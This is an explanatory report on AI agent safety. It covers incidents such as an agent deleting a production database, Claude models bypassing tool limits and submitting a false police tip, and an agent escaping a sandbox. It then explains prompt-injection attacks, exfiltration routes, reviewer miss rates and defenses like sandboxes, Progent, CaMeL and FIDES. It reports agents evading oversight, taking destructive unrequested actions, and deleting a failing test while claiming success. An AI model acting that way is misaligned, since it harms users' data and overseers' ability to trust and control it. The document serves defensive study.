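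Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer as a written confession. In it, the agent lists the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested, and says it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such an answer afterward from the text of the conversation, and nothing guarantees that the answer matches the process that led to the deletion. But Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's. Those instructions were in place and did not stop the request.

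### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data meant to require a key or a fee, and got around the limits of their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

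The detailed cases came from everyday work such as searching the web, analyzing scientific data and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR that summarizes Anthropic's report. Anthropic calls most of the behavior persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. The company thinks it might have avoided some cases if the test instructions had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic filters. Anthropic also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures.

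The PocketOS deletion also looks like persistence. The agent should have stopped to ask when a credential didn't match, but it looked for another one.

Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved killings and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. A person would probably have understood that a false murder tip was not allowed, but the only listed rule it arguably broke was the one against destructive submissions.

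The tip went to spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the incident on September 28, and it notified them on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four others that it disclosed in July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The people who set up the tests had granted this access without knowing it.

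Anthropic's search for these incidents shows how hard they are to count. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might have involved internet access, and found three of the four incidents. The search missed a group of other transcripts that did involve internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a rate of misbehavior, because Anthropic deliberately included many transcripts with no internet access in the larger set.

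### How researchers measure misuse

Real incidents come to light unevenly, so researchers also build tests in which they control what the agent encounters. OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) gives agents desktop tasks in the style of OSWorld, an earlier test of whether agents can operate a computer. *OSGuard* (2026) describes OS-Harm as covering three situations: the user asks for something harmful, the agent encounters a prompt injection, or the model itself behaves harmfully.

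*RedTeamCUA* (2025) focuses on attackers. It also builds on OSWorld, but adds copies of web platforms isolated from the internet, so an attack can start on a web page and end with a change to a file on the computer, as it might in real life, without harming anyone. For each test, the researchers set where the hostile text appears and the computer's starting state. A program then checks what happened to the computer. This is more reliable than reading the agent's final message, which might describe a refusal even though the file is gone, or a success that never happened.

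*OSGuard* adds tests of the situation PocketOS was in, where the user's request is harmless, there is no obvious attacker, and the danger comes from how the agent carries out the task. The tests check individual actions as well as the final result, so they can detect a reckless step that happened to do no damage.

Recent models do much better on some tests of this kind. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes results from the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. In one test, the failure rate was 0.8%, down from 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where the researchers supplied the first part of the model's output, the model behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. A model that rarely starts a reckless action may still continue one already under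 way, and long agent tasks offer many chances for that.

While monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Even at that rate, a company whose agents produce 100,000 responses a day could see up to ten cases daily.

Researchers outside the AI companies have also measured real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, covered 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. Both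 rates are per session, and a session may contain hundreds of responses, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's per-response rates.

Agents may not behave in tests as they do at work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Some test figures may therefore make agents look more reckless than they are. This offers little reassurance about prompt injection, because Hsu and Arnesen studied obstacles in the agent's path, while a real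 attacker can keep changing the attack until it works.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Success rates for prompt injection usually describe a single attempt, but attackers can make many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all fail.

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

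| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a developer makes the model ten times harder to fool, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps when each attempt costs something or risks discovery, but sending another email costs almost nothing.

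The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue in practice. Suppose that a message always works on 1% of agents, because of how their owners have set them up, and never works on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but sending the message 100 times to the same agent also has only a 1% chance of success. A defender who notices the first few attempts and blocks the sender also makes later ones less likely to succeed.

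A success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks may be too low for a patient attacker, who learns from each failure and makes better attempts. An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are can send the same message to everybody. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 agents yield 100 victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Better models or limits outside them

Crane concluded from his own case that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the services an agent connects to must enforce the limits. He wanted keys restricted to particular operations, and destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Others hope that better-trained models will make most of this unnecessary, and a fall from 25.0% to 0.8% in a single test is a reason to take them seriously.

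For preventing accidents, the argument for training is stronger than the argument for limits outside the model. Crane's agent deleted a database during routine work; nobody had searched for a situation that would make it do so. If a newer model makes such errors a thirtieth as often on the same kind of work, its users will lose about a thirtieth as much data to them. Limits outside the model also do little to prevent mistakes within the agent's job. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old photographs, no permission system can identify the ones she would want to keep.

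A low average failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker is searching for the rare inputs on which the model still fails. A limit that blocks an action regardless of the model's output still holds after repeated attempts. Anthropic's design for the fetching tool follows this reasoning, since it doesn't rely on Claude to recognize a malicious address.

But people also make mistakes when they write such limits. Paul found a gap in Anthropic's rule. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to stop agents from changing anything without approval. According to Hardy, Tymshare had a rule for which files programs could open, and every clause that loosened it made some secure program insecure, while every new restriction broke a legitimate one. The last time he wrote the rule down, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

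The case for limits outside the model is still stronger where a single failure would do serious harm, because the model's failure rate would have to be extremely low to withstand thousands of attempts. A sandbox or an approval prompt can set such limits on the device. Railway's simpler remedy lets the deletion go through but gives the customer 48 hours to undo it, so it doesn't depend on telling a good request from a bad one.

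## Limiting what a running agent can do

An agent can run inside a sandbox, its harness can check each tool request against written rules, and a person or another model can approve risky actions before they happen. A sandbox is the strongest of these limits because the operating system or a virtual machine enforces it regardless of what text the model produces. Written rules work only if every way to take an action goes through the code that checks them. Approval depends on the reviewer's judgment at the time of the request.

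### Isolation

The lightest sandboxes use existing operating system features, such as Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code can run its commands inside either. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the default settings let these commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and block network access.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys over an open network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

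A process in this kind of sandbox runs at almost full speed, but it shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let it escape. The sandbox may also cover less than the user assumes. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only commands, so the harness's own file tools, its connectors to other services and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it. A user can put the whole program in a sandbox instead, but Claude Code still needs to write to its own settings folder. Unless the user blocks writes to the sensitive paths in that folder, a hijacked session could plant a hook that runs without any sandbox the next time the agent starts.

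A container gives a program its own view of the files, running processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel. How well it isolates the program depends on how it is set up. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a careful configuration that removes administrative rights, cuts off the network and attaches the project's code as read-only. If the user carelessly attaches the folder where they keep cloud keys, the agent might be able to read them.

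An extra layer called gVisor handles most of a container's system requests itself, so hostile code has much less contact with the real kernel. Pure computation runs at normal speed under gVisor, but simple system requests take about twice as long. Work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower, which matters when a coding agent searches a large project.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Hostile code inside it must break through the software that runs the machine before it can reach the user's system, so the protection depends on how secure that software is. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most of the simulated hardware that a full virtual machine has. Firecracker, a widely used type, can start in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

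The inconvenience of isolating an agent can be a bigger drawback than the loss of speed. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine. Any startup failure made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some had to work with databases on the user's computer. Companies then found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

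| Type | What is separate | What stays shared | Cost in speed | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | File writes and network access | The kernel, and any files the rules let the agent read | Very low | Little setup, but some tools may run outside it |
| Container | View of files, processes and network | The kernel and any attached folders | Low, or high for file-heavy work under gVisor | Needs careful configuration |
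| MicroVM | All of that and the kernel | Attached folders | A separate system has to start and run | Tools, logins and settings have to be carried in |

### SideKernel and the people who don't use a sandbox

Most people who use coding agents may not isolate them. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were running a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one.

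Prasakis expects the real share to be lower, because he recruited through professional contacts, a startup community and Georgia Tech's online groups, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. But the survey may have missed some sandbox users, because 7 of the 35 who said they had never tried a sandbox also said that the one built into their agent was sufficient. If all 7 had it switched on, the share would rise to 33 of 68, just under half.

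Among those who had never used a sandbox, 21 had not considered using one and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The most common complaints from the 33 current and former users were about setting everything up again (8), getting network connections to work (8) and sharing files with the host (7), while only 4 mentioned slowness.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Macs, to remove these obstacles. One command starts a small Linux system with the current folder attached and Claude Code already installed. The agent can request a file from elsewhere on the Mac, and the user approves the request outside the sandbox. The user's Claude login stays on the Mac, where a separate program adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. A switch cuts off internet access except to Anthropic's service, which Claude needs to run.

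The design gives up some safety for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the attached folder. SideKernel also automatically makes network services started inside the sandbox available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could expose a harmful one. The internet switch has no setting to allow only chosen sites.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes in 23 tests, each checking whether a feature exists. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. SideKernel did better at sharing files (8 of 9 tests, against 6 for Docker), and Docker did better at networking (5 of 5, against 3). Prasakis wrote the tests and developed one of the products, and he acknowledges this bias. The tests cover convenience, not resistance to attack. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, and Prasakis gives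 no speed measurements.

A capable agent can escape even a properly used sandbox. Prasakis cites an incident disclosed in July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent found and exploited a chain of flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Permission rules

A sandbox generally applies the same boundary to everything inside it. Permission rules can be more specific, for example by letting an agent email one colleague but not strangers.

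The simplest limit is an allowlist, a list of actions that need no further approval. People tend to write these lists too broadly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands without approval. It gives a figure of 5% for rules that allow every command, and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent, because a Python program can also delete files or contact a website.

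Add-ons could instead declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do. Pirch and colleagues propose that the harness should show these declarations to the user and enforce them at every tool request. One agent they studied, IronClaw, has a rough version of this with four permissions. But a skill's behaviour is harder to predict than an app's, because a skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal. The model chooses the actual tools while it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it runs.

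#### Rules written for each task

An agent's job changes with every request, so a policy written in advance tends to either let attacks through or block legitimate tasks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each request and ordinary code to enforce it.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs to read email and write to Slack, so the language model proposes a looser policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model tightens the policy so that messages can go only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to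 a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the harness blocks the request and the agent finishes the summary.

The update is the weak point because the model that proposes it has also read the hostile email. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool requests that policy *P* allows, an update to *P′* is a narrowing when *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. Any other update is an expansion. To tell them apart, a solver, a program that settles logical questions, looks for a request that *P′* allows and *P* doesn't. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. Even if a planted instruction misleads the model, it therefore can't add to the agent's permissions without approval.

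On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore depend more on the model's skill at writing policies than on the solver's guarantee. The initial policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real user would get few approval requests.

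*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text may cause an automatic update to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if the approver can tell a good expansion of permissions from a bad one. This is difficult because the useful request for Slack and the malicious request for outgoing email both came from messages the agent had read.

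Progent also suits some tools better than others. A rule can easily check the recipient of an email, but a command may be an entire program, and checking its text doesn't reveal everything it will do. Shi and colleagues leave out agents that click on a screen, whose requests may contain only the position of a click.

### Approval by people

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Users approved about 93% of these requests in Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97% by August 2026. Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a single command.

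To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, which may partly explain the low overall rate. The decline is harder to explain this way because the stakes were equally low throughout the session.

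One remedy is to ask for permission less often. In Anthropic's internal use, the operating-system sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because a command that can't leave the project folder or reach the network rarely needs a person's approval.

Many users have chosen the riskier remedy of skipping permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that does this. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can stop an agent that has been off course for a while, but a deletion may finish before anyone reacts.

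Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook, which Claude Code ran on startup. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user accepts the folder.

### Approval by another model

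Anthropic's "auto mode" gives most of these decisions to a second model. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for checking an agent's actions before they run. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Most other actions go through a quick check, and any it flags go through a slower check that includes written reasoning. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

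The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps most planted instructions away from the reviewer. But it also leaves out useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it.

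A reviewer can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through. Anthropic measured both errors, using 10,000 real actions by its employees to measure the first.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes almost all the false alarms but misses more than twice as many real cases. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because an 8.5% false-alarm rate would wrongly block about one in every 12 actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a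 proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. That is far better than 13.6%, and the rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. It is fair to compare auto mode with how people actually behave, and by that standard it does much better. But Anthropic says the 17% is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for important changes to live systems.

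Other evidence in its favor is weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people may choose the two modes for different kinds of work. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, found that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The models resisted nearly all of them without it too, so that test provides little evidence about the reviewer.

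A reviewer that looks for the user's consent can also fail when an attacker deceives the user. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary work. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network could reliably stop this. It has since instructed the reviewer never to approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request.

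### Securing agents as operating systems secure programs

To act as a kernel, as Pirch and colleagues propose, the harness must enforce its limits whatever the model produces. In May 2026 they reported trying 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents. The attacks came from malicious skills or from people allowed to message the agent, and each counted as a success if it worked at least once in three attempts.

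All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw. Seven worked on IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, though four others didn't apply to it. Seven also worked on Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. Eleven worked on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, but it resisted four of the five attacks on the host and the agent's own settings. The sandbox protected the computer from the agent but didn't protect the agent's users from each other. All four agents let one user read another's conversations and sent messages to people they should not have contacted.

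In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October using a different method. The title refers to a processor's most privileged mode, which operating systems reserve for the kernel. Li and colleagues checked current agents for 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Agents can start programs, save files and load extensions, but they have no internal privilege levels and no log that the agent can't alter.

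A count like this doesn't measure risk, because the mechanisms aren't equally important. Li and colleagues also ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. The results matched their analysis for 16, refined it for 7 and contradicted it for 2. They found that an agent could write a file through the command line after its file tool had refused to. When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved conversation, all three programs later loaded it as a message from the user. Stopping a task sometimes left its process running. Helper agents inherited all the permissions of the agent that started them.

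The file experiment shows why it matters where a check is placed. A rule inside one tool does not restrict the other tools, but a sandbox around the whole process applies to them all. Instructions in a prompt meet none of the conditions in an old standard that Li and colleagues use for such checks: a program must not be able to bypass the checks or tamper with them, and someone must be able to verify that they work.

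The comparison with operating systems fails in several ways. For example, modern processors can mark an area of memory as data so that it can't be run as code, but no one can yet mark part of a model's input so that it can't be treated as instructions. Pirch and colleagues therefore want harnesses to label where each piece of text came from and to apply the rules outside the model.

Li and colleagues identify five problems for which they found no operating-system defense to borrow:

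- The agent writes its own activity log.
- It trusts whatever it loads when it resumes a saved session.
- It has no reliable clock and accepts the time that a tool gives it.
- Error messages reach it as ordinary text, which an attacker can write.
- The tokens it uses up (the units of text a model processes) cost money as well as computing power.

### One bug fix through every layer

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in how a program displays dates and submit the change for review. The agent runs in a microVM that contains only the project's folder. Its rules let it edit the code, run the tests and send changes to one branch, a separate line of work in the project. An automated reviewer checks the agent's other actions.

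| What goes wrong | Isolation | Rules for the task | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete the user's photographs | Stops it, because the photographs are outside the microVM | Stop it if they cover commands as well as file tools | Probably stops it |
| A bug report contains an instruction to send out the user's cloud key | Stops it if the key is outside the microVM | Stop it if they forbid the outside address | Probably stops it |
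| The agent overwrites the team's main version of the code | Doesn't stop it, because the agent needs access to the code-hosting site | Stop it, because only one branch is open | Probably stops it |
| The agent runs a command that discards the user's unsaved changes to the code | Doesn't stop it | Stop it only if someone thought to forbid the command | May stop it |
| The agent submits a fix that contains a new error | Doesn't stop it | Don't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

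The rule in the third row has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't reach. Anthropic does this in the cloud version of Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox holds the real key to the code-hosting site. The program checks that each change is going to the agreed branch before it adds the key.

The layers also make up for each other's weaknesses. Because the agent can't reach the photographs and keys, the user can let it run tests without approving each command. The reviewer then matters mainly for actions that have effects outside the microVM, such as sending code to the team.

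None of them helps with the last row. The agent has to edit the code to fix the bug, and the same permission lets it introduce a security hole, whether by mistake or because of a planted instruction. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, on the grounds that the user can inspect them later. Shi and colleagues say Progent doesn't protect against this kind of harm, and give the example of an agent that an attacker tricks into choosing the attacker's product from several the user would accept.

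The same problem affects network access. Claude Cowork must be allowed to contact Anthropic's servers, and a hostile file once caused it to use that access to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account.

Some harm of this kind can be undone. The agent can make its changes in a separate layer of files, which the user inspects before applying or discarding them, and version control can restore any code the team has already committed. For the date error, someone still has to read the proposed fix and notice what is wrong with it.

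## Protecting the data an agent reads

An agent can expose private data even when it works as its user expects. When a user asks about a file, the agent's harness copies the file's text into the model's context, and the model often runs on another company's servers. A sandbox must then allow traffic to those servers, even if it blocks every other network address.

### From the device to the model and back

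If a user asks an agent for her next flight number, the harness might search her mailbox and add the matching messages to the context. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness on a customer's own machine may still send prompts, retrieved documents and tool results to the model's provider. An agent like Codex sends the same messages again at each later step until it shortens the history.

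Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that an agent with permission to read a record needs separate authorization to disclose it to a hosted service. Permission prompts on phones and computers mostly cover only reading, so a user who lets an agent open her Documents folder may not realize that some of its contents will leave the computer.

| Where the data are | Who can read them | What limits how long they stay |
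|---|---|---|
| Files, messages and screen on the device | The user and any program with the right permission | The user's own deletions |
| The model's context | The harness and, for a hosted model, the provider | The end of the session, or a shortened history |
| The provider's servers | The provider's systems and staff with access | The provider's retention terms |
| Activity logs | Anyone who can open them, such as an employer's administrators | Redaction and a deletion date |
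| The agent's memory | Later sessions, and anyone who can open the memory file or account | Expiry dates and the user's deletions |
| Training sets | The developer, and possibly other users if the model repeats the text | Excluding the data before training starts |

A complete log helps an investigator reconstruct a theft, but it also creates another copy of the private data. OpenAI recommends recording who started a task, which tool the agent used, where the data went and what changed, while leaving out or redacting sensitive content. Qi and colleagues recommend protecting an agent's memory with access controls and expiry rules, and storing as little sensitive data in it as possible.

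### What happens to a Doubao user's screen

Outsiders find it hardest to check what data a provider keeps on its servers, as the Doubao phone shows. In a video that spread widely in China, a user found their bank balance visible on the phone and on other devices logged into Doubao. According to Sacks, other users then posted videos showing card balances, unpaid bills and digital-currency wallets exposed in the same way. The original video is no longer online, but a screen recording is.

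ByteDance said that the assistant doesn't store screen content in the cloud for training. An industry expert quoted in *Southern Metropolis Daily* said that the cloud model processes the data without storing them, and that data from each new task overwrite the old. Sacks adds that the phone uploads an image of the screen for each step of a task that needs planning. The assistant's memory of user preferences, such as iced coffee without sugar, is off by default and stays on the device.

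These statements don't explain how a balance reached a second device. Doubao may copy conversations between a user's devices, including an answer that mentioned the balance. ByteDance could then truthfully say that it keeps no screen images, even though its servers still held the number. Nobody has published evidence that settles this. In March 2026, Sacks found it unclear which data stay on the phone and when data go to the cloud. A researcher could detect the uploads by monitoring the phone's network traffic, but confirming that ByteDance deletes the images would require access to its servers.

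The screen also shows other people's data. When the assistant reads a group chat, it may upload messages from friends who never agreed to this and may not know that the phone has an agent. The data-law scholar Wang Yuan has proposed a form of consent that adapts as an agent's use of data changes, although he warns that too many pop-ups become ineffective. But even with well-designed pop-ups, only the phone's owner gives consent. Another Chinese proposal, to process chat logs and photo albums only on the device, would protect friends better because it doesn't depend on anyone's consent.

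### The lethal trifecta

A provider that deletes everything promptly still can't protect a user whose agent sends her data to an attacker. Such a theft needs the three ingredients of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Consider an agent that can read a user's medical letters, search the web for clinics and send email. A web page with planted instructions could get it to email the letters to a stranger. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks the theft:

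- **No private data.** If the agent searches the web in a session without access to the letters, the planted instructions have nothing to steal.
- **No untrusted content.** If the agent works only with the letters and the user's own requests, the attacker's text never reaches the model.
- **No way out.** If the agent can only display its answer on the user's screen, the planted instructions may spoil the answer, but the letters stay where they are.

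Companies usually fix a reported flaw by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, according to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. This is difficult because even loading an image or opening a link can leak data. In a 2025 demonstration that Willison describes in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, the security firm PromptArmor planted instructions in a web page posing as a technical guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out through its own browser. Restricting the browser to a list of approved sites would have prevented this, provided that none of those sites could pass data on to the attacker.

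Users can also assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from different companies, and sometimes a single tool provides all three parts. A connector for GitHub could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and could publish proposed changes. Willison has little faith in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

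An email agent has all three abilities by design, and removing any one would make it nearly useless. The alternative is to let it keep them but block the particular actions that combine them dangerously.

### CaMeL

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and checking the labels before the data go anywhere. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the idea to agents. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

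1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and keeps it away from the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. Before it sends the reminder, it checks whether the user's rules trust that address, and if not, it asks the user.

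Willison had proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, without the tracking in step 4. The DeepMind researchers found that without this tracking, a hostile note in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then follow the steps the user wanted but send the message to the attacker.

The design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model does a simpler task, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own device. The company that hosts the privileged model then receives the user's request but none of her email.

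### FIDES and its labels

CaMeL's program is complete before any data arrive, so it can't handle a request like "do whatever is on my to-do list". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. It can look at data when it needs to, but is permitted fewer actions afterward.

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One says whether it is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists the people who may read it. If the model combines two items with trust labels *t*₁ and *t*₂ and reader lists *R*₁ and *R*₂, the result gets the label

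(*t*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *R*₂) = (*t*₁ ⊔ *t*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where T ⊔ U = U.

In other words, one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read both ingredients may read the result.

Ordinary code then checks each tool request against two rules. The trusted-action rule allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows data with the reader list *S* to go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning every recipient is on the list.

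Suppose Ana asks her agent to deal with the new messages in her inbox. In one of them, Carl, who works at another company, asks for a salary file that only Ana and her manager, Ben, may read.

| Step | Trust label | Who may read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads Carl's email | The email is untrusted, so the context becomes untrusted | Ana and Carl |
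| The agent opens the salary file | The file is trusted, but the context stays untrusted | Ana and Ben for the file, only Ana for the context |
| The agent asks to send the file to Carl | Refused: untrusted data influenced the request | Refused: Carl may not read the file |

The agent may open the file because this changes nothing and sends nothing out. The system blocks the last step, whether or not the model recognizes Carl's email as suspicious. In practice, Microsoft's researchers let an agent send data if either rule permits it. Ana can therefore still send Carl the file if she asks the agent herself in a new session, before any untrusted text enters the context.

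FIDES is also designed to keep the context trusted for as long as possible. It stores Carl's text in a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to tools without reading it. To check whether an email contains a meeting request, the planner can have a quarantined model answer only yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a planted instruction.

These guarantees have limits. Someone has to label the data correctly, and Willison admits he finds security policies difficult after two decades in the field. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary. FIDES also doesn't stop indirect leaks, in which an observer infers a secret from the actions the agent takes.

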